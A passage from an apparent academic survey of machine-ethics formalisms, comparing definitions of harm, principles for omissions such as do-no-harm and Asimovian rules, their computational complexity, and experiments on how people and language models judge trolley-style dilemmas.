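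Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero, although the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do. To judge whether the drug harmed the patient, they would compare it with giving no drug.

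The reply answers the objection, but it makes the same prescription harmful or harmless depending on the question asked. Beckers and colleagues raise a similar objection to direct harm, that modellers can get the result they want by choosing which effects to ignore. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who measure the effects of medical treatments also have to specify a baseline and which causal paths to include. That is a good defence of a measuring tool, but a program that returns verdicts still needs someone to make these choices, which can involve moral judgements. For instance, the default in the golf-club example depends on whether Alice owes Bob the clubs.

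A default utility has the same weakness. Beckers and colleagues point out that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The two cases have the same causal model and differ only in the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition attributes harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could try to rescue him. If the officer tries, one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if he does not, a second sharpshooter will. The officer does not try, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Because the first sharpshooter did not actually fire, the modeller may hold that fact fixed and imagine a successful rescue. The officer then counts as having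 harmed the soldier, and even as having strictly harmed him, although the officer could not have saved him.

In an expanded version of their paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss a simpler case. An officer can order two soldiers to shoot someone, but one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer says, so the victim dies whether or not the officer gives the order. Beckers and colleagues agree that blaming an officer who gives no order is much less plausible than blaming one who orders the shooting. They set the problem aside because it affects definitions of causation in general, not just their definition of harm. That is fair in theory, but it does not help a program that has to judge the officer.

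Another objection concerns harms that someone later repairs. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he ends up no worse off than the default, so the theft counts as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues can still report a direct harm equal to the sum stolen. To get this result, Beckers and colleagues would need a default higher than what Bob had at the start.

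The definition by Beckers and colleagues can also be hard to check in practice, because a program may have to search through every alternative act and every set of facts to hold fixed. The drug model has a continuous range of doses, so no program could list them all. Beckers and colleagues expect that many of the policies people want to evaluate need only a few variables, and that modellers can simplify larger models.

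Neither definition settles how to combine harms to different people. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious method, multiplying each harm by its probability and adding up the results, is not always appropriate. Suppose one act is certain to kill five people, and another exposes each of five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Both have an expected toll of five deaths, so a program that only adds up expected harms must treat them as equally bad.

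## When failing to prevent a harm is impermissible

An agent can do wrong by failing to act. If someone watches a child drown in shallow water, a program that only compares acts with doing nothing cannot classify this as wrong, because the person did nothing. To forbid it, the program needs a principle about harms that the agent could have prevented.

### Two principles about harm

Lindner and colleagues define one principle that ignores harms an agent fails to prevent and one that covers all of them. Both start from the harmful facts that hold at the end of a plan.

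- The *do-no-harm principle* permits a plan if each of these facts would still hold however many of the plan's actions we replaced with the empty action.
- The *Asimovian principle* permits a plan if no alternative plan would have avoided any of them.

The do-no-harm principle always permits doing nothing, because an empty plan has no actions to replace. The Asimovian principle takes its name from the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".

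In Switch, the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever, because the one man would otherwise have lived. It permits doing nothing, even though five people die. In Footbridge, it also forbids the push and permits doing nothing.

The Asimovian principle forbids every option in both cases. If the agent pulls the lever, one man dies, and doing nothing would have avoided his death. If the agent does nothing, five people die, and pulling the lever would have avoided their deaths. The principle applies to each harm separately, regardless of what harm the alternative would cause. The number of people harmed and the severity of the harm make no difference, so every option would still be forbidden if a thousand people were on the main track and the man on the side track would only sprain an ankle.

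This can happen even when only one person is in danger. In the earlier example, Veronica can save Betty from drowning only by breaking her arm. The principle forbids the rescue because doing nothing would avoid the broken arm, and it forbids doing nothing because the rescue would avoid the drowning. It permits a plan only if that plan avoids every harm that any plan could avoid.

These verdicts count any sequence of actions as a "plan". Lindner and colleagues' formal definition is narrower and requires a plan to reach the agent's goal, which in Switch is that the five survive. Doing nothing does not reach that goal, so under the formal definition it would not count as an alternative, and the Asimovian principle would permit pulling the lever. But Lindner and colleagues clearly intend the broader meaning, since they pass judgement on the "empty plan" and their procedure for checking the principle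 omits the goal.

### Why the Asimovian principle is stricter

Every plan that the Asimovian principle permits is also permissible under the do-no-harm principle. If the Asimovian principle permits a plan, no alternative plan avoids any of the harms in its outcome. The do-no-harm principle requires only that leaving out some of the plan's actions would not avoid any of these harms. The plan meets this requirement because leaving out actions produces one of the alternative plans.

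The reverse does not hold. Doing nothing in Switch satisfies the do-no-harm principle but not the Asimovian one.

The proof assumes that the agent could carry out the shortened plan. The error described earlier in the formula for skipped actions breaks this assumption, because a shortened plan can then skip a drowning that no real alternative would have prevented. The correction suggested there restores the proof.

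### An earlier attempt to program the First Law

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had already tried to build part of Asimov's law into planning software. One of their examples is a program that someone tells to free up disk space, and which deletes irreplaceable files to do so. They proposed two kinds of constraint:

- `dont-disturb` forbids the agent to make a given condition false at any point if it was true at the start. It overrides the user's orders.
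- `restore` requires only that the condition be true again at the end. The user's orders override it.

Under a `dont-disturb` constraint that protects files that have no backup, the agent could copy a file to tape and then delete it. If it couldn't make the copy, it would have to refuse to delete the file.

Both constraints use the state before the act as their baseline. Suppose a robot lifts an injured man off a railway track and later lays him back on it. Neither constraint forbids this, since he was already on the track before the robot acted. The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues does forbid it, because he would be safe if the robot had not put him back. But their principle is more lenient about harm that the agent later repairs, which `dont-disturb` forbids.

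Any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is consistent, even if two of them protect opposite conditions, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. The deadlock in Switch therefore cannot arise. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent is the only cause of change, so their model cannot represent a runaway train.

They called an agent *vigilant* if it prevents people from harming themselves, and suggested extending the constraints to cover what other people do. They urged caution because the agent does not know what people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy up while they are still working. They also expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying, and warned that an agent with incomplete information might neglect useful work to keep checking for dangers it could prevent.

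### What it costs to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues prove how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether each principle permits a given plan. Their *do-no-instrumental-harm principle* consists only of the means condition from the doctrine of double effect.

| Principle | What the program has to examine | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | Each action in the plan | Polynomial time |
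| Do-no-harm | Every way of leaving out actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Every way of deleting harmful effects | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same deletions, plus some quick checks | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Every final state the agent could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every plan that might avoid one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

In a *co-NP* problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a program can show that a plan violates the do-no-harm principle by naming a harm and the actions to leave out, then tracing the shortened plan. A "yes" answer generally has no such shortcut, so the program may have to rule out every shortened version of the plan, and a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion of them. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class.

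The proof of hardness turns a standard logic problem into a plan. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions. The plan has one action for each variable. Keeping the action makes the variable true, and leaving it out makes it false. Some shortened plan avoids the harm only if some assignment satisfies all the conditions, so a fast test for harm would also solve the logic problem quickly. (As printed, the construction never allows the harm to disappear, apparently because one effect has the wrong truth value. Reversing that value fixes it.)

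A *PSPACE* problem needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Researchers widely believe that the hardest PSPACE problems are harder than anything in co-NP, though nobody has proved it. The Asimovian principle belongs in this class because the alternatives need not resemble the original plan. Deleting steps from a ten-step plan gives 1,024 versions, counting the original. If the agent can instead choose among five actions or do nothing at each step, there are over 60 million sequences of the same length. A plan that avoids the harm may be much longer than the original, and may even be too long to serve as a short proof that the harm was avoidable.

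Deciding whether inaction is permissible can be as hard as planning. If the modeller counts failing to reach some goal as a harm, the Asimovian principle forbids a robot from standing still exactly when some plan reaches that goal. The program must therefore solve the planning problem to decide whether the robot may stand still.

These are worst-case results, and a program can check a trolley case immediately. A working robot can limit the search, as the consequence engine does by simulating a few dozen single movements. A limited search can make the program treat an avoidable harm as unavoidable, but not the reverse, because finding a plan that avoids the harm proves that it was avoidable. A robot with too little time to search will therefore tend to judge its own failures to help permissible.

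### Representing an omission

The planning programs do not represent omissions separately, since the empty action stands for everything the agent did not do. Other programs represent omissions explicitly.

#### As an event with opposite effects

In the 2018 model of Berreby and colleagues, an agent omits an action when the action is possible and the agent does not perform it. An omission has the opposite effects of the action. Braking stops the car from moving, so the effect of omitting to brake is that the car is moving. The program uses these effects only to trace causes, and the omission does not change the state of the world. Since the collision requires a moving car, the program derives that omitting to brake caused the collision.

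Berreby and colleagues tie each omission to a particular action to avoid "negative events", which philosophers find problematic. A person who sits still therefore makes many omissions at once, one for each action they could have taken.

This method works when the missing action would have directly removed something the harm needed, but it fails for less direct rescues. Suppose a patient is bleeding to death, and calling an ambulance would automatically bring a crew who would stop the bleeding. Under the rule in the 2018 text, making the call prevents the death because it causes the treatment that prevents it. But omitting the call only makes it true that nobody has called, which is not a precondition of bleeding to death. The program therefore does not count the omission as a cause of the death, even though it would count the call as preventing it.

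The timing rules also make an action impossible for one step after the agent omits it, so that the same omission doesn't recur at every step. As a side effect, a driver who hesitates at time 1 cannot brake until time 3, even if the brakes work, and in a short run this delay can make a death unavoidable.

#### As a causal law

In the logic of *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026), the modeller writes laws that state directly what an omission causes. One law might be that if Anna does not help a child, the child drowns. Given this law and Anna's omission, the program infers that the child drowns. Olson justifies treating omissions as causes on the grounds that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally. But the law is true only if nobody else helps. If Ben pulls the child out, the program has to conclude that the child both drowned and survived, unless the modeller wrote in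 an exception.

The logic judges *maxims*, which combine an action or omission with its purpose. Following Kant's Formula of the Universal Law, the agent imagines a world in which everyone with the same purpose behaves the same way. If willing that world contradicts willing the maxim, the maxim is impermissible. In one of Olson's examples, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure:

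1. Everyone wants time for leisure, so in the imagined world nobody helps anyone.
2. Nobody can live without help from someone else at some point, so Karli is not alive in that world.
3. Karli has to be alive to will anything, including her maxim, so she wills both that she is alive and that she is not.

Karli must therefore help someone at some point, but it doesn't follow whom she must help or when. Suppose instead that her maxim is to ignore only one particular drowning child. Olson's rule for generalising a maxim replaces the child with "someone", so in the imagined world everybody who wants leisure leaves someone unhelped. Everyone could still get the help they need in that world, so the same background facts produce no contradiction, and the logic permits Karli to walk past the child.

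#### As something the agent could have prevented

Logics of choice define responsibility by comparing the choices open to each agent. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) uses STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that". *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) traces the ideas of active and passive responsibility to this work. An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if the outcome was not inevitable and the agent's choice guaranteed it whatever anyone else did. An agent is *passively* responsible if the agent could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently, given what everyone else did.

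De Giacomo and colleagues describe active responsibility as making something happen and passive responsibility as letting it happen, but their definitions do not quite match that description. Suppose bystanders do nothing while a child drowns.

| Who could have saved the child? | Is each bystander actively responsible? | Is each bystander passively responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| The only bystander | Yes | Yes |
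| Either of two bystanders alone | No | Yes |
| Two bystanders, but only together | Yes | No |

In the last row, neither bystander could have saved the child while the other stood still, so neither is passively responsible. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, discuss a similar case in which several men are pushing and any one of them could stop without changing the outcome. They add *contributive* responsibility, which applies to an agent in a group whose choices together guarantee the outcome but would not guarantee it without that agent's choice. Both bystanders meet this definition.

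If we treat scheduled events as fixed, the Asimovian principle forbids exactly those plans that would make the agent passively responsible for some harm. These harms include those the agent inflicts, since someone who pushes a child into the water could also have prevented the drowning by choosing differently.

Passive responsibility is a weak basis for blame. De Giacomo and colleagues use the example of a robot that looks after a plant and does not know whether it will rain. Suppose the robot has one chance to water the plant, and the plant dies if it gets no water or too much. The robot waters it, it rains, and the plant dies. The robot could have prevented this by doing nothing, but doing nothing would have killed the plant in dry weather. De Giacomo and colleagues call passive responsibility *inexcusable* only if the alternative would have avoided the harm that occurred and would have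 done at least as well however the environment behaved. The robot therefore has an excuse here. It would have no excuse if extra water were harmless and the plant had died because the robot didn't water it, since watering would have kept the plant alive in any weather.

There is always a strategy that no other beats in this sense, so a program that forbids only inexcusable failures to avoid one specified harm always permits something. But Switch has two harms. If the program tests each death separately, both options remain inexcusable. If the single aim is that nobody dies, no strategy can achieve it, so the program permits everything.

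Finding such strategies is harder than the planning problems above. It is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Lorini, Longin and Mayor also distinguish what agents know before they choose, after they choose but before they learn others' choices, and once everyone's choices are public. A bystander who learns only afterwards that nobody else called for help could have prevented the death, but may not have known that at the time.

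### One robot and two people in danger

In the robot experiments described earlier, a robot sometimes failed to save either of two others because it tried to reach both. *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) proposes using double effect to resolve this dilemma. It models actions, causes, intentions and values, so deciding whether an action is permissible means checking whether a formula is true.

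The doctrine's four conditions suggest why this could work. Moving towards one person is not bad in itself. The robot intends that person's safety, and the other person's fall is not a means to it. Saving one person is a good enough reason to accept the other's fall, since at least one of them would be lost anyway. The robot may therefore save either person, though the doctrine gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

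Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect would not reach this verdict, because it requires a positive total, and one survivor and one death add up to 0. Subtracting the total for doing nothing would again correct the result.

The other principles give these verdicts, assuming the robot can save exactly one of the two:

| Principle | Switch: pull | Switch: do nothing | Two people: save one | Two people: do nothing |
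|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

The Asimovian verdict on the two people is especially unhelpful, because it treats saving one of them as no better than letting both fall. A weaker version could forbid a plan only if some alternative avoids one of the plan's harms without adding another. Saving one person would then be permissible, but doing nothing would not. In Switch, both options would be permissible, because each avoids a harm only by adding another. This version always leaves a permissible option, but the program would still have to check all the alternatives.

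In a companion abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), Bentzen argues that autonomous vehicles and many rescue robots should follow a rule stricter than double effect, under which an action's effects should make things better for most of the people involved and worse for nobody. This rule forbids pulling the lever in Switch. He reserves double effect for military settings and for disasters, where many lives may be at stake, and simple utilitarianism for very remote cases. He acknowledges that the exact boundaries between these contexts are difficult to draw.

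### Is allowing a harm as bad as doing it?

Whether the do-no-harm principle is too lenient depends partly on whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, which philosophers have long disputed. James Rachels argued that the difference has no moral importance in itself. In his best-known example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the second man's behaviour was no better than the first's.

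Philippa Foot defended the distinction with a different pair of cases. A driver is hurrying to save five people. In one version, the driver passes another person who needs rescuing, and that person dies. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone on the road. One person dies and five live in both versions, but most people find it acceptable to keep driving only in the first.

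The do-no-harm principle distinguishes Foot's cases as she would want. If the agent doesn't drive, the person who needs rescuing still dies, while the person on the road lives. But the principle also permits the man in Rachels's example to watch his cousin drown. Someone who thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters can still believe in a duty to rescue, especially when rescue is easy, so a program that represents this view needs more than the do-no-harm principle.

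A program that judges doing harm differently from allowing it also needs a reliable way to tell the two apart. Berreby and colleagues label omissions separately for this reason, without taking a side in the dispute over the distinction. The planning format counts only the empty action as allowing, so the way the modeller describes a case can determine how it is classified. If a machine keeps a patient alive until someone presses a button, pressing the button does harm. But if the machine runs only while someone keeps pressing the button, the patient dies when that person takes the empty action, which the do-no-harm principle permits. Withdrawing aid raises the same difficulty.

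If the distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent it has no moral importance, the program can ignore it and compare outcomes. It then has to search through everything the agent could have done and weigh the harms against each other, because forbidding every harm leads to the Asimovian deadlock, in which no option is permissible.

A program also has to limit which harms count. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, point out that each of us could help to prevent a great many bad events, even if we consider only omissions people are aware of. One proposal they examine is that a person's role determines which omissions they are responsible for. A program could follow this proposal by checking only harms within the agent's role. A care robot would then have to prevent its own patient's falls but not every fall in the building. The modeller would have to specify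 that role, because preconditions and effects determine only which falls the robot could prevent.

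## Do the programs match human judgements?

Builders of moral reasoning programs usually test a rule on Switch and Footbridge, but a program that simply forbade touching people would also pass, without representing how anyone is saved.

A better check requires experiments that change one feature of a story at a time. These can show whether people distinguish a means from a side effect, how much the distinction affects their judgements, and whether they are responding to the causal route or to a feature that usually accompanies it, such as physical force.

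### Do people distinguish a means from a side effect?

Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, reports an early experiment in which 40 people judged either Switch or Footbridge. The difference between the cases gave a chi-square of 29.0. It would have been 40 if everyone had accepted the action in one case and rejected it in the other. Two groups of 20 would produce a chi-square of 29.0 if, for example, 19 people accepted throwing the switch and 2 accepted the push. The participants had trouble explaining their judgements. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

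In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put a series of such dilemmas to a large number of people online. They found that the pattern of judgements fitted double effect and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion.

Mikhail's explanation is that people unconsciously analyse an act into an end, means and side effects, much as they analyse a sentence into its grammatical parts. He set out this research programme in *Universal moral grammar* (2007), which borrows its concepts from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. His analysis treats the prevention of a bad effect as a good effect, so saving the five can serve as the agent's end in both cases:

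| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| End | Preventing the train from killing the five | Preventing the train from killing the five |
| Means | Throwing the switch, turning the train | Touching the man, throwing him, causing the train to hit him |
| Side effects | The train hits the man, and he dies | The man dies |

The man's death is a side effect even in Footbridge. The push is wrong because the agent commits *battery*, the legal term for harmful or unwanted contact, as a means. Battery here includes the train's contact with the man. In Switch, the only battery is a side effect.

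Several programs no longer classify the push as forbidden once a modeller separates the man's death from the stopping of the train. Mikhail separates the two from the start, and the push is still wrong in his analysis because being hit counts as a harm in itself. However, he assumes in his diagrams that the train would have killed the five, whereas the programs try to derive this from a model of the scene.

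### How large is the difference?

Switch and Footbridge differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show the effect of any one difference. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, therefore wrote 18 pairs of stories, with the two stories in each pair meant to differ in only one way. Six pairs compared an action with an omission, six compared a means with a side effect, and six compared harm through physical contact with harm at a distance. The analysis covered 332 people who completed the study online. They rated each act or omission from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

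The averages in this table are calculated from the published difference for each pair. The last column gives the share of explanations that could account for the person's own ratings.

| What makes the harm worse | Average difference in rating | Range across the six pairs | Adequate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action instead of omission | 0.89 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 81% |
| Means instead of side effect | 0.46 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 32% |
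| Contact instead of no contact | 0.47 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 60% |

People distinguished a means from a side effect, and the difference was statistically significant in all six pairs, but it was typically small. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 1.12 points for the pair about a burning and averaged about a third of a point for the other five.

Three of the stories allow a more direct comparison, because each has a man on a footbridge and five people in the path of a boxcar:

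| Who | What he does | Change in rating from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis | Pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it on the side track | |
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar to slow it down | 0.50 lower |
| Frank | Pushes the man in front of the boxcar to slow it down | 1.07 lower |

Frank's act therefore scores 1.57 points below Dennis's, and about two thirds of that gap comes from the difference between pushing a man and dropping him with a lever. The programs' tests for means give Evan and Frank the same result. Lindner and colleagues' planning model can separate them only through the bad rating that the modeller assigns to pushing. That rating captures more of the gap in people's judgements than the means condition does.

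Mikhail's analysis could also distinguish Frank's act from Evan's. Frank commits battery when he touches the man, when he throws him and when the boxcar hits him, while Evan touches nobody. A rule based only on whether the agent uses any battery as a means would treat the two acts alike, but a rule that counted batteries would rate Frank's as worse.

People also differed widely in how they compared the two acts. The standard deviation of the difference between Dennis's and Evan's ratings was 1.68, more than three times the average difference, so many people probably rated the acts the same or even preferred Evan's. A program that returns "permitted" for one and "forbidden" for the other represents a modest difference in average opinion as a categorical one.

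### Is the causal route responsible?

Dennis's and Evan's cases differ in more than whether the death is useful. Dennis's lever moves both the man and the threat, the boxcar, while Evan's moves only the man. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, suspected that the target of an act matters more than whether the act uses someone.

In the first experiment, 56 students at the University of Göttingen read four stories and rated from 1 to 6 whether someone should act. In one version of each story, the act redirected the threat, and in the other it exposed the smaller group of victims to it. In the bomb story, someone could either throw a bomb from a restaurant onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or, in the other version, throw a guest onto the bomb. In all four stories, students tended to recommend acting on the threat and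 advised against acting on the victims. The difference was 1.71 standard deviations, which is very large. The two versions of the bomb story also differed in distance and physical contact, but the other stories avoided this problem and gave nearly the same results.

Acting on the victims in these stories also meant using them, so this experiment could not separate the two explanations. The second one could, because it included a version of Loop. A train is heading for a bus with 10 passengers. Each of 123 students read one of three versions and rated whether an employee should act:

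| What the employee does | Role of the harm to the 2 passengers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the train to a side track with a bus carrying 2 passengers | Side effect | 4.85 |
| Diverts the train to a loop, where a bus carrying 2 passengers stops it | Means | 4.74 |
| Pushes cars that shove a bus carrying 2 passengers into the train's path | Means | 3.73 |

The loop version made explicit that the train would reach the 10 passengers if the other bus were not there. Students recommended diverting the train almost as strongly as when the harm was a side effect. Moving the victims lowered the rating by about a point, even though nobody touched them.

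This result counts against programs that forbid diverting the train in Loop for the same reason that they forbid the push. HERA does this, as does the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues once a modeller adds the loop. But the result doesn't show that people completely ignore whether harm is used as a means. With about 40 students in each group, the 0.11-point difference between the first two rows has a rough 95% interval from 0.3 points in Loop's favour to 0.55 points against it. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect as small as most of those that Cushman and colleagues measured.

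Other evidence puts Loop in the middle. Hauser and two colleagues had earlier found that people judged it less acceptable than Switch but more acceptable than Footbridge. Waldmann and Dieterich object to the wording of Loop, the only version that described the man as "a heavy object" before revealing that he was a man. This may have made his death more vivid. But responses from about 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, in 42 countries, also support placing Loop between the other two. A program whose only verdicts are "permitted" and "forbidden" can't reproduce an intermediate judgement, so it has to group Loop with either Switch or Footbridge.

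#### Comparing the fate of one thing

Waldmann and Dieterich explain their results with what they call *intervention myopia*. People compare what happens to the thing the act moves, with and without the act, and give less weight to everything else. In Switch that thing is the train, which will kill either five people or one, so the comparison favours acting. In Footbridge it is the man, who dies if pushed and lives if not, so people give less weight to the five.

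This is a counterfactual comparison, like the ones some programs make, but it covers only part of the scene. A program could imitate it by rerunning the model without the act and giving extra weight to differences in the path of whatever the act directly moved. Such a program would match the students' judgements better than one that weights all differences equally, but by design it would give less weight to what happens to the people it is supposed to save.

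The same idea explains people's judgements about a missile heading for an airliner. People preferred to move the airliner behind a private jet, so that the missile hit the jet, rather than move the jet into the missile's path. The preferred option moves the airliner, whose passengers benefit.

Even so, there is evidence that people's moral judgements depend partly on causal analysis. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between means and side effects, and between actions and omissions, also affect how people represent events with no moral content. They present evidence that the distinctions influence moral judgements through these non-moral representations. If so, people resemble the programs that first build a neutral causal model and then apply a moral principle to it. This supports the general design more than any particular test for means.

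Results were similarly mixed for a set of 46 dilemmas that varied physical force, intention, whether the victim would have died anyway, and who benefits. All four factors affected people's judgements, and the effect of one depended on the others. A program that checks each condition separately and forbids an act if any condition fails cannot represent this interaction.

### Predicting ratings from intentions

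The closest match between a formal model and human ratings is in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015). The model uses an *influence diagram*, a causal diagram that also contains the agent's decisions and how much the agent values each outcome. It finds the agent's best choice, removes an outcome from the diagram, and finds the best choice again. If the choice changes, the model classifies that outcome as intended.

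In Switch, the agent would make the same choice if we removed the harm to the one person, so that harm is a side effect. If we removed the threat of death to the five, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch, so the agent intends to save them. In Loop, the agent would make the same choice if we removed the man's death, but not if we removed the collision with him. The agent therefore intends to hit him but not to kill him, much as in Mikhail's analysis.

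The definition identifies the smallest *group* of outcomes whose removal changes the choice. It should therefore handle the case of two men pushed off the bridge together, which HERA fails to handle. If neither collision happened, pushing the men would be pointless, so the agent intends the pair of collisions.

Since observers don't know what an agent values, the model starts with assumptions about what agents usually want and updates them on seeing what the agent does. It then predicts how many people will find the act permissible:

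*permissibility* = 0.8 × *intention score* + 0.2 × *lives score*

The intention score falls as an intention to harm becomes more likely, and the lives score rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 100 people 11 versions of Switch in which an agent called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether the act was permissible, whether Hank acted in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he acted in order to save those on the main track. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

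The fit is impressive, but it doesn't test the distinction between means and side effects, because in every version the people on the side track contribute nothing to the rescue. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked Loop only against earlier findings that people judge it less permissible than Switch. The model doesn't classify the man's death in Loop as intended, so it explains those findings only if hitting him counts as a harm.

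The experiment shows how people infer intentions. Participants were most inclined to say that Hank meant to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the train towards his brother. Someone who diverts a train from one stranger towards five probably has a reason to want the five dead. A program with the usual conditions of double effect would also forbid that act, but because the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. Participants seem to treat this disproportion as evidence of a bad intention. The numbers of lives saved and lost therefore also affect the intention score, so the 0.8 in the formula doesn't mean that they count for little.

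Other experiments have found that people regard saving the greater number as acceptable in some circumstances but not as required, whereas utilitarian programs make throwing the switch obligatory. The experiments also found that people don't accept trading one life for another, but the proportionality rule of Berreby and colleagues permits killing one person to save one.

### When the victim would die anyway

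*Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) tested a prediction from HERA's models about how hard people find a dilemma. Throwing the biggest passenger out of the sinking boat described earlier leaves nobody worse off, because he would drown anyway, whereas in Switch somebody is worse off whichever option the agent takes.

They express this with a *Pareto principle*, which forbids an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the boat case, this principle and utilitarianism both require the crew to act. In Switch, utilitarianism requires throwing the switch, but the Pareto principle permits either choice. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find a dilemma harder when the two principles give different answers.

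Sixty people compared Switch, the boat, and a pregnancy in which doctors can save either a woman or her triplets. The pregnancy has the same causal structure as Switch. For each pair, participants picked the harder decision, assuming they should aim to save lives.

| Pair | Choices of the harder dilemma |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and Switch | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 |
| Switch and boat | 44 and 16 |

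The pattern matches the prediction, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports the 38–22 split as significant at the 5% level, though an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. Participants also used a slider to rate how difficult their chosen dilemma was, and these ratings did not differ significantly. The boat dilemma was the only one of its kind in the comparison, so the split could be due to something else about boats or mothers. Kuhnert and colleagues call for a replication with more people and better-balanced materials.

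The experiment also does not show whether people consider the act permissible, since a decision can be easy and still be wrong. It does suggest that people notice whether a victim was already doomed, which a program can determine only by working out what would have happened without the act.

### Language models

A language model has no explicit rule for prevention or for means. It produces a verdict from the wording of a story, so researchers have to test it as they test people, by varying the story's causal structure and seeing how the answers change.

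*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn causal graphs into stories. In each story, the harm was a means or a side effect, avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and the result of an action or an omission. Each of 50 scenarios was written in all eight combinations, giving 400 items. People and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, judged a harm less permissible and more intended when it was a means and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference.

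That last result is odd, because the difference between action and omission was the largest of the three effects that Cushman and colleagues found in people. The generated stories may have made the contrast less vivid than stories written by hand. If so, the agreement between people and models is as much evidence about the stories as about the people or the models.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, did find an effect of omission. The models they tested favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question asked about acting or refraining. A consistent rule about causes would not produce that reversal. Newer systems have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are best read as describing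 those earlier models.

One could also combine the two kinds of system, with a language model translating a story into a formal model and a solver applying the moral principle. This translation is the reverse of Fränken and colleagues' procedure and is harder, because the words "the train hits him and stops" don't determine whether the formal model should contain one event or two. The solver would apply its rule consistently to either version.

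A test of such a system should therefore examine the translation as well as the verdict. If researchers only compared verdicts with human ratings, a bad translation and a bad rule could cancel out and produce a verdict that matches. To test the translation, they could reword a story without changing its facts and check whether the causal model stays the same. They could also generate a story from a known graph and check whether the system recovers that graph.

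### What agreement can show

Matching human judgements on a few famous cases is weak evidence that a rule is right, because rules that disagree elsewhere agree on those cases. Most of the formal tests for means give the expected answers in Switch and Footbridge but disagree about a case with two men on a bridge. Cases where the rules differ are more informative, but for many of them nobody has asked enough people for their judgements.

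It is also unclear which judgements a program should match. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) discuss findings that one dilemma can change how people judge the next, often in only one order. Waldmann and Dieterich gave each student only one kind of intervention because, in pilot research, the effect disappeared when the same people saw both. Cushman and colleagues gave everyone all the stories, in varying orders. If people judge two cases alike once they see them side by side, it isn't obvious whether a program should copy their judgements from before or after the comparison.

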